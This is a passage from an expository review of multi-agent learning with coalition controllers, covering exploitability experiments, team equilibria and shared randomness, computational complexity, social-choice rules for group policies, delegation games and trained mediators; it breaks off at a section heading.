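Shao and colleagues tested the table method on one game and the deep method on three. In each case, they estimated exploitability by freezing the learned policies and training a new policy for each controller against them. If this training doesn't find the best reply, the estimate is too low.

In the three-position game, where coalition 2 tries to match coalition 1, the table method came close to equilibrium after about 4,000 episodes and then fluctuated slightly. Coalition 1 mostly stayed where it was, and coalition 2 moved to join it.

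The four-room game has two coalitions and a hundred positions, so the networks take 200 numbers as input. Both coalitions gain from spreading out and from avoiding each other, and coalition 2 also receives a penalty for moving to other rooms. Coalition 1's trained controller detected which room coalition 2 occupied and kept its agents away from that room. Training took up to seven days on one graphics processor.

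In the predator-prey game, four coalitions move on a 5 × 5 grid. Coalition 1 chases coalition 2, which chases coalition 3, which chases coalition 4. Rewards did not clearly rise during training, which is unsurprising because, apart from the penalty for moving, whatever a predator gains its prey loses. Exploitability, a more informative measure here, fell towards zero but kept fluctuating between 0 and 100.

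In the fourth game, in the supplement, each of two coalitions tries to form a target pattern in its own corner of a grid without overlapping the other. Exploitability settled near zero after about 15,000 episodes.

The supplement compares the mean exploitability in each game with that of a baseline.

| Game | Method | Baseline | Shao and colleagues' method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-position matching | Tables | 2,355.35 | 471.40 | 80% |
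| Four rooms | Deep learning | 3.13 | 2.16 | 31% |
| Predator-prey, four groups | Deep learning | 131.43 | 38.75 | 71% |
| Target patterns | Deep learning | 2.69 | 1.39 | 48% |

Exploitability figures aren't comparable between games because the rewards have different scales. In the matching game, coalition 2 loses about 1,414 for each step in which the two coalitions are in entirely different places, so an exploitability of 471 is about a third of the penalty for one such step.

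The baselines are rather weak. In the matching game, each controller used ordinary Q-learning without seeing the other coalition's distribution. In the other games, the baseline was the same deep method with the rivals' distributions hidden. But the best replies used to measure exploitability were based on full information. Even a baseline controller that made the best use of its limited information would therefore look exploitable, so some of the improvement over the baselines must come from seeing the rivals rather than from better learning. The experiments also track distributions, as in the limit of infinitely many agents, so they don't test how well the policies work for a finite number of agents.

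### When can separate agents act as one player?

Separate agents also have to carry out the group's policy, which can be a problem when they have to randomise. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails. The team gets 1 if the teammates match each other and differ from the opponent, and 0 otherwise. If both teammates can see the result of a coin flip that the opponent can't see, they can follow it and win half the time, whatever the opponent does.

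If the two teammates can only toss separate coins, they can't guarantee a winning probability above 1/4. Let x and y be their probabilities of choosing heads. The team wins with probability xy if the opponent chooses tails and (1 − x)(1 − y) if the opponent chooses heads. The product of these two probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. An opponent that knows x and y can choose the side that gives the team the smaller probability. The lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) derive the same values for a version in which all three coins must match.

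A team whose members choose independently can guarantee at most its payoff in a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) investigates how inefficient this solution can be compared with others. The loss can grow quickly with team size. If ten teammates must all match each other and differ from the opponent, flipping one shared coin guarantees a 1/2 chance of success, but flipping separate coins guarantees only a 1/1,024 chance.

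If a team without a shared coin is treated as a single player, the game may also have no equilibrium. In the two-teammate game, the team can win at least 1/2 against any given opponent strategy, but the opponent can hold any given strategy of independent teammates to 1/4 or less. An equilibrium would have to give the team at least 1/2 and at most 1/4, so none exists. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) gives an example with two teams of two that has no equilibrium for the same reason. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions if each team has its own shared source of randomness.

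Teammates don't need to communicate during the game to share a coin. Farina describes a team that writes several joint plans in advance, puts each in an envelope and picks one envelope at random just before play. The members can also use a common clock to make the choice, if they all start the same random number generator from it. This takes software agents very little computation, but the opponent must not be able to reproduce the sequence, or the team in the coin game would never win.

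In the coin game, advance coordination works as well as a controller. But in longer games like bridge, members learn different things as they play, so private messages during the game can help more than advance coordination. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024) credits Celli and Gatti (2018) with showing the promise of coordination before play. It also describes a 2018 algorithm by Farina and colleagues that computes plans for this coordination by treating the team as a single player that forgets some of what it has seen.

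### Does the loss survive in very large groups?

In *Nash Equilibria for Exchangeable Team against Team Games, their Mean Field Limit*, Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2022) conclude that large teams don't need common randomness, although small ones do. For a class of games between infinitely large teams, they prove that there is an equilibrium in which all members of a team follow the same rule and randomise independently. They also show that these policies are approximately an equilibrium for large finite teams.

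This conclusion can't hold for every reward function. Suppose a team of any size plays the coin game, and its reward is the share of pairs of members who both choose the side that the opponent didn't. A shared coin still guarantees 1/2. With independent choices, if members choose heads with an average probability of x, the reward is at most x² when the opponent chooses tails and (1 − x)² when it chooses heads. One of these is always 1/4 or less, so independent choices guarantee at most half as much as a shared coin, however large the team is. But if the reward is the share of members who differ from the opponent, independent coins also guarantee 1/2.

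When members draw independently, the team's distribution stays close to its average, whereas a shared coin makes it random. Which is better depends on how the reward changes with the share of members on a side. If the reward is proportional to that share, or has diminishing returns to it, the average distribution is at least as good as the random one. If there are increasing returns, as when members gain from matching each other, a shared coin can do better. A shared coin can therefore help the controller of a large fleet if its agents gain from concentrating in a place that the rival can't predict.

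### Learning to act as a team without a controller

Donmez and colleagues ask whether separate agents can learn to play as a team without a controller or a shared coin. They start from fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player assumes the others will keep choosing actions in the same proportions as in the past. This doesn't work well for teammates. In the coin game, an agent whose partner has chosen heads half the time can't tell which side will match the partner's next choice.

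In Team-Fictitious Play, each agent keeps a running average of every other team's joint actions. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each team reconsiders its action while its teammates repeat theirs. That member chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(u(a)/τ), where u(a) is the reward it expects from a, given the other teams' averages and its own teammates' latest actions, and τ is a "temperature". At low temperatures, it nearly always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

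In the coin game, an agent will probably choose heads if its partner last chose heads, so the two usually make the same choice. If the opponent also begins to choose heads, the pair wins very little by staying with heads, so eventually one teammate switches to tails at random and the other follows. Over many rounds, the pair's record resembles that of a team with a shared coin.

The guarantee concerns the exploitability of the teams' average play, with each team counted as one player. In the long run, it is at most

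τ × log |A|,

where |A| is the number of combinations of all the agents' actions and the logarithm is natural. The coin game has 8 combinations, so the bound is about 0.21 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.01. But at low temperatures, teammates rarely make the random switch that lets them change sides. In another version, each agent reconsiders independently with probability δ, which avoids having to pick one member per team but adds an error that vanishes as δ approaches zero.

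Donmez and colleagues prove this for zero-sum potential team games. Each team in such a game has a potential, a number that changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. The teams' potentials must add up to zero, and teams must affect each other only in pairs. The market isn't such a game, because the total to be shared depends on how much everyone sells.

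A potential doesn't have to be the team's total reward. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains 9 by defecting, whatever the other does, so the potential rises by 9 with each defection and is highest when both defect. Two agents that followed Team-Fictitious Play, each using its own reward, would therefore learn to defect most of the time. The rule can coordinate agents without a controller, but it doesn't get them to act against their own interests.

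In simulations with two teams of four agents, Team-Fictitious Play came close to equilibrium, while two standard learning rules, smoothed fictitious play and multiplicative weights, did not. Teams whose members acted as one player from the start converged fastest. The theorem gives no speed of convergence and applies to average play rather than play in any one round. Because a team mostly repeats its last action, an opponent that responded to the latest round instead of the average could win most of the time.

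### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium between teams?

Replacing separate teammates with a controller can make computing an equilibrium much easier. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) studies games between two teams in which teammates receive the same reward, one team's gain is the other's loss, and every agent randomises independently. It proves that finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the individual agents is PPAD-complete even with two agents on each side, which means it is as hard as finding one in an arbitrary game.

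| Contest | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One player against one, zero-sum | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Independent team against one opponent, zero-sum | CLS-complete |
| Two independent teams with at least two members each, zero-sum | PPAD-complete |
| One player against one, not zero-sum | PPAD-complete |

CLS is a smaller class within PPAD, containing problems that a gradual downhill search will always solve, though possibly after a very large number of steps. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals note in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that, against a single opponent, algorithms can find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision. Anagnostides and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists for two agents on each side unless every problem in PPAD can be solved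 in polynomial time. They leave open how hard it is to find a rough approximation whose precision stays fixed as the game grows. Their result also helps explain why several natural learning methods fail to converge in two-against-two contests.

If each pair has a controller, the contest is between two players, and linear programming solves it in polynomial time. This advantage shrinks in large teams, because a controller with 30 agents and two actions for each has over a billion joint actions. It also depends on the contest being zero-sum. The last row of the table covers two controllers whose interests only partly conflict, and Nash Q-learning has to solve a game of that kind at every update.

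Even in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium can be hard to compute when teammates want different things. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) lets teammates coordinate their random choices, but only through plans that every member would be willing to follow. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with just two teammates and one opponent. The proof takes any two-player game, gives one player a dummy teammate with only one action, and sets the dummy's reward so that all three rewards add up to zero.

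## Who chooses the group policy, and whose interests does it serve?

In the models above, each controller has a goal, usually to maximize its members' average reward. If the members are all alike, they have no reason to dispute this goal. But if they differ, the policy that is best on average may be bad for some of them, so it matters who chooses it.

### Four ways to set a policy

A designer may impose the policy, one member may dictate it, the members may vote or bargain over it, or an outside provider may set it. Suppose one controller runs all three sellers in the example market. To separate profit from revenue, let each unit cost 4 to produce and let the market price be 16 minus the total quantity. The price net of cost is then 12 minus the total quantity, as before.

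| Who sets the policy | Quantities | Sellers' profits |
|---|---|---|
| A designer who maximises average profit | Any three that add up to 6 | 36 in total, in any proportions |
| Member 1 | 6, 0, 0 | 36, 0, 0 |
| A majority of the members | For example 3, 3, 0 | 18, 18, 0 |
| All members, bargaining | 2, 2, 2 | 12, 12, 12 |
| A provider paid a share of revenue | 8 in total | 32 in total, before the provider's fee |

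Buyers would notice a difference only in the last case, where the provider wants 8 units sold because revenue peaks there, at 64, although the sellers' profit peaks at 6 units. With rival groups in the market, this bias can help the sellers, as a later section explains. In the other cases, the sellers supply 6 units and the conflict is only among them. A majority vote may never settle it, because two members can always vote to take whatever the third has. Members can also vote on which controller to accept, which is a different question from how it should act.

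Outsiders can also limit what controllers do. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents get 4 each if both hunt a stag, while an agent that hunts hare gets 3. A guardrail that changes every choice to hunting hare lowers their combined payoff from 8 to 6.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a policy gives nine members of a coalition +1 each and the tenth −5, and the alternative gives everyone 0. The policy's average is 0.4, so a controller that maximises the average adopts it. If every member had the same chance of being the tenth, each would expect to gain 0.4 and so have reason to agree. But if the tenth is always the same slow robot, that robot loses 5. The other nine gain enough to compensate it, but the coalition would need a rule for sharing rewards as well as a policy.

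A designer can protect such a member by changing the objective. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the average with a welfare function that balances a platform's efficiency against fairness to its participants. One option, the generalised Gini function, ranks members from worst off to best off and gives the worse off more weight. If the worst-off member counts more than 1.8 times as much as each of the others, the controller rejects the policy, because that member's weighted loss (more than 1.8 × 5) exceeds the others' combined gain of 9. A controller that considers only the worst-off member would reject the policy however much the other nine gained.

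### Harsanyi's theorem

Giving members weights and adding up their rewards may look like just one option among many. But the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a controller that meets a few conditions must act as if it were doing this. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, states the conclusion as

U(p) = α₁U₁(p) + … + αₙUₙ(p) + β,

where p is a lottery (a set of outcomes with known probabilities), U_i is member i's expected utility, U is the controller's, and every weight α_i is positive.

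The theorem assumes that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility. People often don't, but a learning agent built to maximise expected reward does.

The controller must also rank lotteries by expected utility, which rules out some egalitarian controllers. Suppose two agents want an indivisible prize worth 1. A controller that maximises the lower of their two expected rewards would rather toss a coin than give the prize to either agent, because the coin toss raises that lower reward from 0 to 1/2. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because it never prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes.

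Another premise, the Pareto condition, says that the controller is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is, and prefers one if some members prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Suppose the egalitarian controller instead maximises the expected value of the lower reward in each outcome. It now ranks lotteries by expected utility, but it would choose a certain 0.3 for each agent over the coin toss, which always leaves one agent with nothing. Both agents would prefer the toss, so this choice violates the Pareto condition. An egalitarian designer therefore has to give up either expected utility or the Pareto condition.

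Finally, everyone must agree on the probabilities, which is the premise that Critch's result, discussed below, drops.

The theorem is fairly robust to small changes in the other premises. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a controller violates the Pareto conditions by at most some amount, its utility is within half that amount of a weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) obtain weighted sums even when members can't compare some options.

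None of this determines the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers need not measure well-being. The problem is clear with AI agents, because an engineer can double an agent's reward function without changing how the agent ranks policies, and if the weights stay the same, this doubles the agent's influence on the group policy.

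### Bargaining

Suppose two members share a machine for a day, and the group policy maximizes the sum of their rewards. The full day is worth 10 to member 1 and 30 to member 2, and part of a day is worth a proportional amount. The policy therefore gives member 2 the machine all day. If an engineer measures member 2's reward in units ten times as large, the full day counts as 3 for member 2, and the policy gives the machine to member 1 instead.

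Nash's bargaining solution avoids this by maximising the product of the members' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If both would get nothing, and member 1 has the machine for a share x of the day, the product is 10x × 30(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. Changing the units multiplies every possible product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. If member 1 could earn 4 elsewhere, the product becomes (10x − 4) × 30(1 − x), and member 1 gets the machine for 70% of the day.

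Bargaining therefore favours members with good alternatives. In the ten-member example, the tenth member can block the harmful policy if everyone gets 0 without an agreement. But an agent that its owner has placed under a controller can't refuse anything, so the designer would have to decide what it is entitled to.

### Voting over policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, look for rules that use only each member's ranking of policies, so that the scale of its rewards doesn't matter. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, which makes it impractical for members to rank them all and vote. Instead, they describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid, or polytope, and a member's score for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume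 taken up by policies the member likes no better than that one.

This makes it possible to adapt several rules from voting theory:

- The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest sum of scores.
- The max-quantile rule makes the lowest score as high as possible.
- Approval voting picks the policy that the most members score above some threshold.
- The proportional veto core lets any 40% of the members, say, veto 40% of the policies.

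Under the max-quantile rule, every member's score is at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many members there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity. Because the polytope is convex, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so every member likes that policy at least as much as 1/e of all policies. The central policy doesn't depend on what the members want, so the algorithm searches for one with a higher minimum score.

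Some of the other rules are hard to compute. Approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, and if members approve only their favourite policies, even a good approximation is hard to find. How hard the Borda rule is to compute is an open question.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector that can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well. With five agents that each cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 for the policy that maximised the sum of rewards, 0.29 for the one that favoured the worst off, and about 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. With ten agents that cared about random sets of warehouses, the figures were 0.20, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.06 respectively. However, the researchers gave the agents' penalties randomly chosen scales and then measured the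 results with those scales removed, which favours rules that ignore scale. Adjusting all rewards to a common range before adding them up would have been a stronger baseline.

A rule that ignores scale doesn't distinguish a large loss from a small one. Suppose the ten-member coalition can adopt the harmful policy with any probability. The table includes a rule from *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) that gives each member an equal share of the probability to assign to its favourite action.

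| Rule | Probability of the harmful policy | Tenth member's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 100% | −5 |
| Borda | 100% | −5 |
| Equal shares of probability | 90% | −4.5 |
| Max-quantile | 50% | −2.5 |
| Nash bargaining, with 0 if talks fail | 0% | 0 |
| Worst-off member | 0% | 0 |

If the tenth member stood to lose 5,000 instead of 5, only the average-reward controller would change its choice, because the total would be negative. The others would keep the same probabilities. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) extends the idea of equal shares to subgroups: no subgroup should be able to do better by using its own share of the probability.

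Scores based on volume also depend on how the designer lists the options. If the designer adds a second, trivially different version of the harmful policy, the polytope changes from a line to a triangle. The max-quantile rule then gives the two versions a combined probability of 71%, up from 50% for the original version alone.

A designer may be using a voting rule without having chosen one. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and a designer could train a controller on its members' comparisons in the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the learned reward, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda scores. Suppose three members rank three plans in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Plan A beats each of the others by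 three votes to two. But B has the higher Borda score, because it wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the trained controller prefers B. If the designer first replaces the members' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, as many developers do, the controller prefers A. The paper also discusses the problem of near-duplicates, which affects this method too.

### Members with different beliefs

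Members may also disagree about what will happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and later Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked what a controller should do for two such members if its policy is to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one by its own estimate without being worse for the other. Let o be everything the controller has observed so far, and let P_i(o) be the probability that member i's original beliefs gave to those observations, given the controller's actions. The controller must choose the action that maximises

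w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o],

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed starting weights and E_i is an expected value according to member i's beliefs. A member therefore gains weight when its predictions come true.

The controller can choose at random between whole policies at the start, so the pairs of expected rewards it can achieve form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights. Member i's expectation is a sum over the controller's possible observations o, with each term multiplied by P_i(o), the probability that member i assigns to o. If the members have the same beliefs, these factors are equal and the members' relative weights stay fixed whatever the controller observes, which gives Harsanyi's formula.

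Suppose two members start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 9. If each member keeps its own forecast for the next day, whatever today's weather, a second day of rain makes the ratio 81 to 1.

Both members can want this arrangement. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between two people who value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. They disagree about the cake's colour, but rain works equally well. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to the first member when it rains and to the second when it's dry, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If neither weight is more than twice the other, it splits the cake, and otherwise it gives everything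 to the same member whatever the weather. (At exactly 2 to 1 it is indifferent between the two, but it still can't give both members 27.)

It is less clear whether the controller should settle such bets. The two members together get 30 from the bet and 40 from splitting the cake, whether or not it rains. They both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the chance of rain. Members bargaining for themselves would accept the bet, but a designer who cares about what they actually receive has a good reason to refuse it. The loser will also want to back out once the weather is known. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement depends on the parties' willingness to honour it afterwards, although a controller that carries out the actions itself could enforce it.

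Critch lists further limits of the result, which assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. It gives members no incentive to report their beliefs and preferences honestly. It also does not specify the starting weights, so a controller that serves one member and ignores the other is still Pareto-optimal.

Differences in patience can also shift the weights. In an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They could each pay $1 million once to expand it and earn $6 million a year from then on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never does. Their total discounted payoff is $13 million if they expand immediately, $13.5 million if they never do, and $14.1 million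 if they wait two years. Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles every year, because (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, so a controller that maximises the total eventually chooses what Alice prefers, and it must keep track of the date to do this. A rule that ignores the date can reach only about $13.7 million, by expanding with a fixed probability each year. The policies in Shao and colleagues' m-coalition game depend only on the current situation, so they would have the same limitation if members differed in patience.

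### When each principal has its own agent

The people or firms behind the agents may not want what the agents' reward functions measure. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies principals who each delegate to one agent. In its example, two self-driving vehicles each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A vehicle's agent gets 6 for taking the motorway, or 3 if both vehicles take it, and 2 for taking the beachfront road, or 0 if both take it. The passengers have somewhat different preferences.

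| Vehicle 1, vehicle 2 | Agents' rewards | Passengers' rewards | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Each agent does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get half of their best possible total. This is partly a problem of control, because Agent 1 doesn't share its passenger's preference for the beachfront, and partly a problem of cooperation, because the agents fail to avoid congestion that leaves them both worse off. Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment (what the agents want) and capability (how well they pursue it), which gives four measures.

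| Measure | Definition | Value if both take the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment, IA | 1 minus half the distance between an agent's and its principal's rewards, after putting both on a common scale | 1/3 and 5/6 |
| Individual capability, IC | How far an agent gets from its worst reply to the others towards its best | 1 and 1 |
| Collective alignment, CA | 1 minus the average distance between each agent's rescaled reward and the group's, with more weight on agents with stronger preferences | 1/3 |
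| Collective capability, CC | How much of the gap between the agents' worst equilibrium and their best total they close by cooperating | 0 |

Subtracting a midpoint from the rewards and dividing by the size of the remaining variation puts them on a common scale. In the example, this size is 1 for passenger 1 and 3 for passenger 2 and both agents. Individual alignment is 1 if an agent and its principal have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.

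The main theorem limits how far the principals' average reward, Ŵ, can fall below its highest possible value, Ŵ*:

Ŵ* − Ŵ ≤ (4K/n) × Σ_i m̂_i(1 − IA_i) + r* × [(W₀ − W_ε) + (1 − CC)(W* − W₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from misalignment, where n is the number of principals, m̂_i is the size of principal i's variation in reward, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. In the square brackets, W* is the agents' highest average, W₀ is their average in their worst equilibrium, and W_ε is their average in the worst approximate equilibrium that their individual mistakes allow. The bracket adds the loss from mistakes to the loss from poor cooperation, and r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder R arises because this conversion rate may differ between pairs. R is zero if the rate is the same for every pair, or if all the agents want the same thing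 and r* is chosen suitably.

The bound can be loose. When both vehicles take the motorway, the passengers average 2.5 out of a possible 5, a shortfall of 2.5. The bound is 3.67, with 2.33 from the misalignment term and 1.33 from the rest. This is larger than the shortfall in the worst outcome, which is 3.5 when both vehicles take the beachfront. In this game, the theorem is more useful for identifying the sources of loss than for predicting its size.

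Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They set three of the measures to 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 games at each step. The principals' average reward rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern also held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the bounds became looser. The effect of collective capability is partly built into the experiment, which selects outcomes in which the agents achieve the total that the chosen value implies. In a separate test, alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from samples of play, because observers rarely see what the agents could have achieved by acting differently.

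The principals may not get their best total even if every agent is fully capable and perfectly aligned with its principal, and the agents cooperate perfectly. Alignment depends on an agent's preferences, not the scale of its rewards, but that scale affects which outcome maximises the agents' joint total. In the machine-sharing example, suppose the two members are principals and member 2's agent counts every ten units of reward as one. Both agents are perfectly aligned, but their joint total is highest when member 1 has the machine all day. The principals then get a total of 10 instead of a possible 30. The outcome is still Pareto-optimal, since any change would hurt member 1. To guarantee the best total as well, the conversion rate between an agent's reward and its principal's must be the same for every pair.

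### Many principals behind one controller

Sourbut and colleagues' model pairs each principal with exactly one agent, and they leave other arrangements to future work. A central controller often has several principals, and it can't be perfectly aligned with all of them unless they have the same preferences. Suppose the two passengers share a controller that runs both vehicles and can easily avoid congestion by sending them down different roads. There are two ways to do this, and the agents' rewards sum to 8 in both, so a controller that maximises that sum is indifferent between them. But the passengers' total is 6 in one case and 10 in the other. Better cooperation can't fix this, because the problem is the controller's objective.

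One could extend the model to competing coalitions by replacing each coalition's principals with a single principal whose reward is a weighted sum of theirs. The four measures and the bound would then apply to the contest between controllers, but they wouldn't measure how a controller treats individual members. In the ten-member coalition, a controller that maximised the average reward would have a perfect alignment score of 1 even though the tenth member lost 5.

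## Why would a self-interested agent hand its decisions to a controller?

If the tenth member of that coalition is free to refuse the controller, it can act for itself and get 0 instead of −5. A controller that needs its members' consent therefore has to offer each of them at least as much as they could get by refusing.

Game theorists call such a controller a mediator, and Monderer and Tennenholtz gave the standard definition in 2009. Each agent decides whether to let the mediator act for it, and the mediator then chooses the actions of all the agents that agreed. It has a separate joint policy for every possible set of delegating agents, so a mediator for three agents needs seven policies and one for ten agents needs 1,023. The mediator can't control an agent that refuses, and an agent that delegates can't then act for itself. In the general definition, agents can also send the mediator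 messages. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) explains that a mediator that receives only each agent's decision on whether to delegate can support every equilibrium that a mediator with richer messages can.

### The mediated prisoner's dilemma

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent can also delegate its decision to a mediator. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for it.

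| | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 defects | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| Agent 1 delegates | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

If agent 2 acts for itself, agent 1 gets the same reward by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator then defects on agent 1's behalf. If agent 2 delegates, agent 1 gets 2 by delegating, 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore a best reply to anything agent 2 does, and it is an equilibrium for both agents to delegate and get 2 each. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate, but it loses nothing either and so has no reason not to delegate.

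Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediator that achieves the highest possible total reward and to which each agent is willing to delegate if the others do. A game is symmetric if all agents have the same options and the same prospects. When every agent delegates, the mediator can pick the joint action with the highest total reward and assign the roles at random, so that each agent expects an equal share of that total. If one agent refuses, the mediator has the others play an equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy. (Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has one.) The agent that refused can then get at most its reward in that equilibrium, which is never more than an equal share of the highest total.

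The example market is symmetric. Suppose a mediator sells 2 units for each of the three sellers if all of them delegate, and otherwise sells 3 for each seller that does. With full delegation, each seller earns 12. A seller that withdraws faces sales of 6 from the other two, so the best it can do is sell 3 and earn 9. (Buyers have the opposite interest, since delegation doubles the net price.)

Delegation depends on what the mediator plans to do when only some sellers delegate. If it simply did its best for the sellers that delegated, a seller that withdrew would earn 16, like the outsider facing a controlled pair, so every seller would want the other two to delegate without it.

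### Withdrawing together

An agent that can't gain by withdrawing alone may still gain by withdrawing with others. Moreno and Wooders (1996) credit Robert Aumann with the idea of a strong equilibrium, in which no group of agents can all do better by changing their actions together. A strong mediated equilibrium applies the same condition to delegation, and the market mediator meets it. If two sellers withdraw together, the third still sells 3, so the two can earn at most 20.25 between them, compared with 24 if they stay. All three together can't earn more than the 36 they already have.

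In a symmetric game, a fair outcome may still give some agents a reason to withdraw together. Suppose three agents each name a partner, and two agents that name each other get 6 each while the third gets nothing. A mediator can match a random pair, which gives each agent an expected reward of 4. An agent that withdraws alone gets nothing, because the mediator matches the other two. But two agents that withdraw together and name each other get 6 each, and the mediator can't stop them because it controls only the third agent.

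Moreno and Wooders consider the test too strict, because it lets a group block an agreement with a deviation that the group's own members wouldn't stick to. This objection led Bernheim and colleagues to their coalition-proof equilibrium. Even if we accept it, the fair outcome in the partner game is still unstable, since neither member of the pair could get more than 6 from anyone else. For other games, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* compares mediators that have different information, and identifies a natural class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups.

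### Training a mediator

In these examples, the designer knows the game and can write the mediator's policy by hand. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a mediator for games too complicated for this, so they trained one alongside the agents. Each agent learns only from its own reward, and delegating is one of the actions it can try. The mediator's reward is the sum of its current delegators' rewards, and it sees only what they see, plus who has delegated.

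Agents may stop delegating to a mediator trained on this reward alone, so Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints. Let V_i(C) be agent i's expected reward when C is the set of delegators.

- **Incentive compatibility.** An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would have done by staying out: on average over the coalitions that form with i in them, V_i(C) ≥ V_i(C without i).
- **Encouragement.** An agent that stays out must not do better than it would have done by joining: on average over the coalitions that form without i, V_i(C with i) ≥ V_i(C).

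A mediator that copied what the agents would have done anyway would satisfy both constraints exactly, so there is always at least one solution. To find a good one, the researchers use Lagrange multipliers, which turn each constraint into a weight in the objective. When the mediator chooses actions for delegator i, it maximises

Σ_{j in C} V_j + λ_i V_i − Σ_{j not in C} μ_j V_j,

where λ_i and μ_j are positive weights that change during training. After each batch of experience, the program lowers log λ_i by α × [V_i(C) − V_i(C without i)], where α is a learning rate. If agent i would have done better outside, the bracket is negative and λ_i rises, so the mediator pays more attention to i's reward. The weights μ_j change in the same way when outsiders do better than they would by joining. All this requires an estimate of what an agent would have received if it had chosen differently, so the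 mediator has a critic network that predicts rewards for agents inside and outside the coalition.

Ivanov and colleagues stress that the last term means only that agents that delegate to the mediator cooperate less when the coalition is incomplete, not that the mediator punishes outsiders. That describes their experiments well, but the formula rewards the mediator for anything that lowers an outsider's reward.

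### What the trained mediators did

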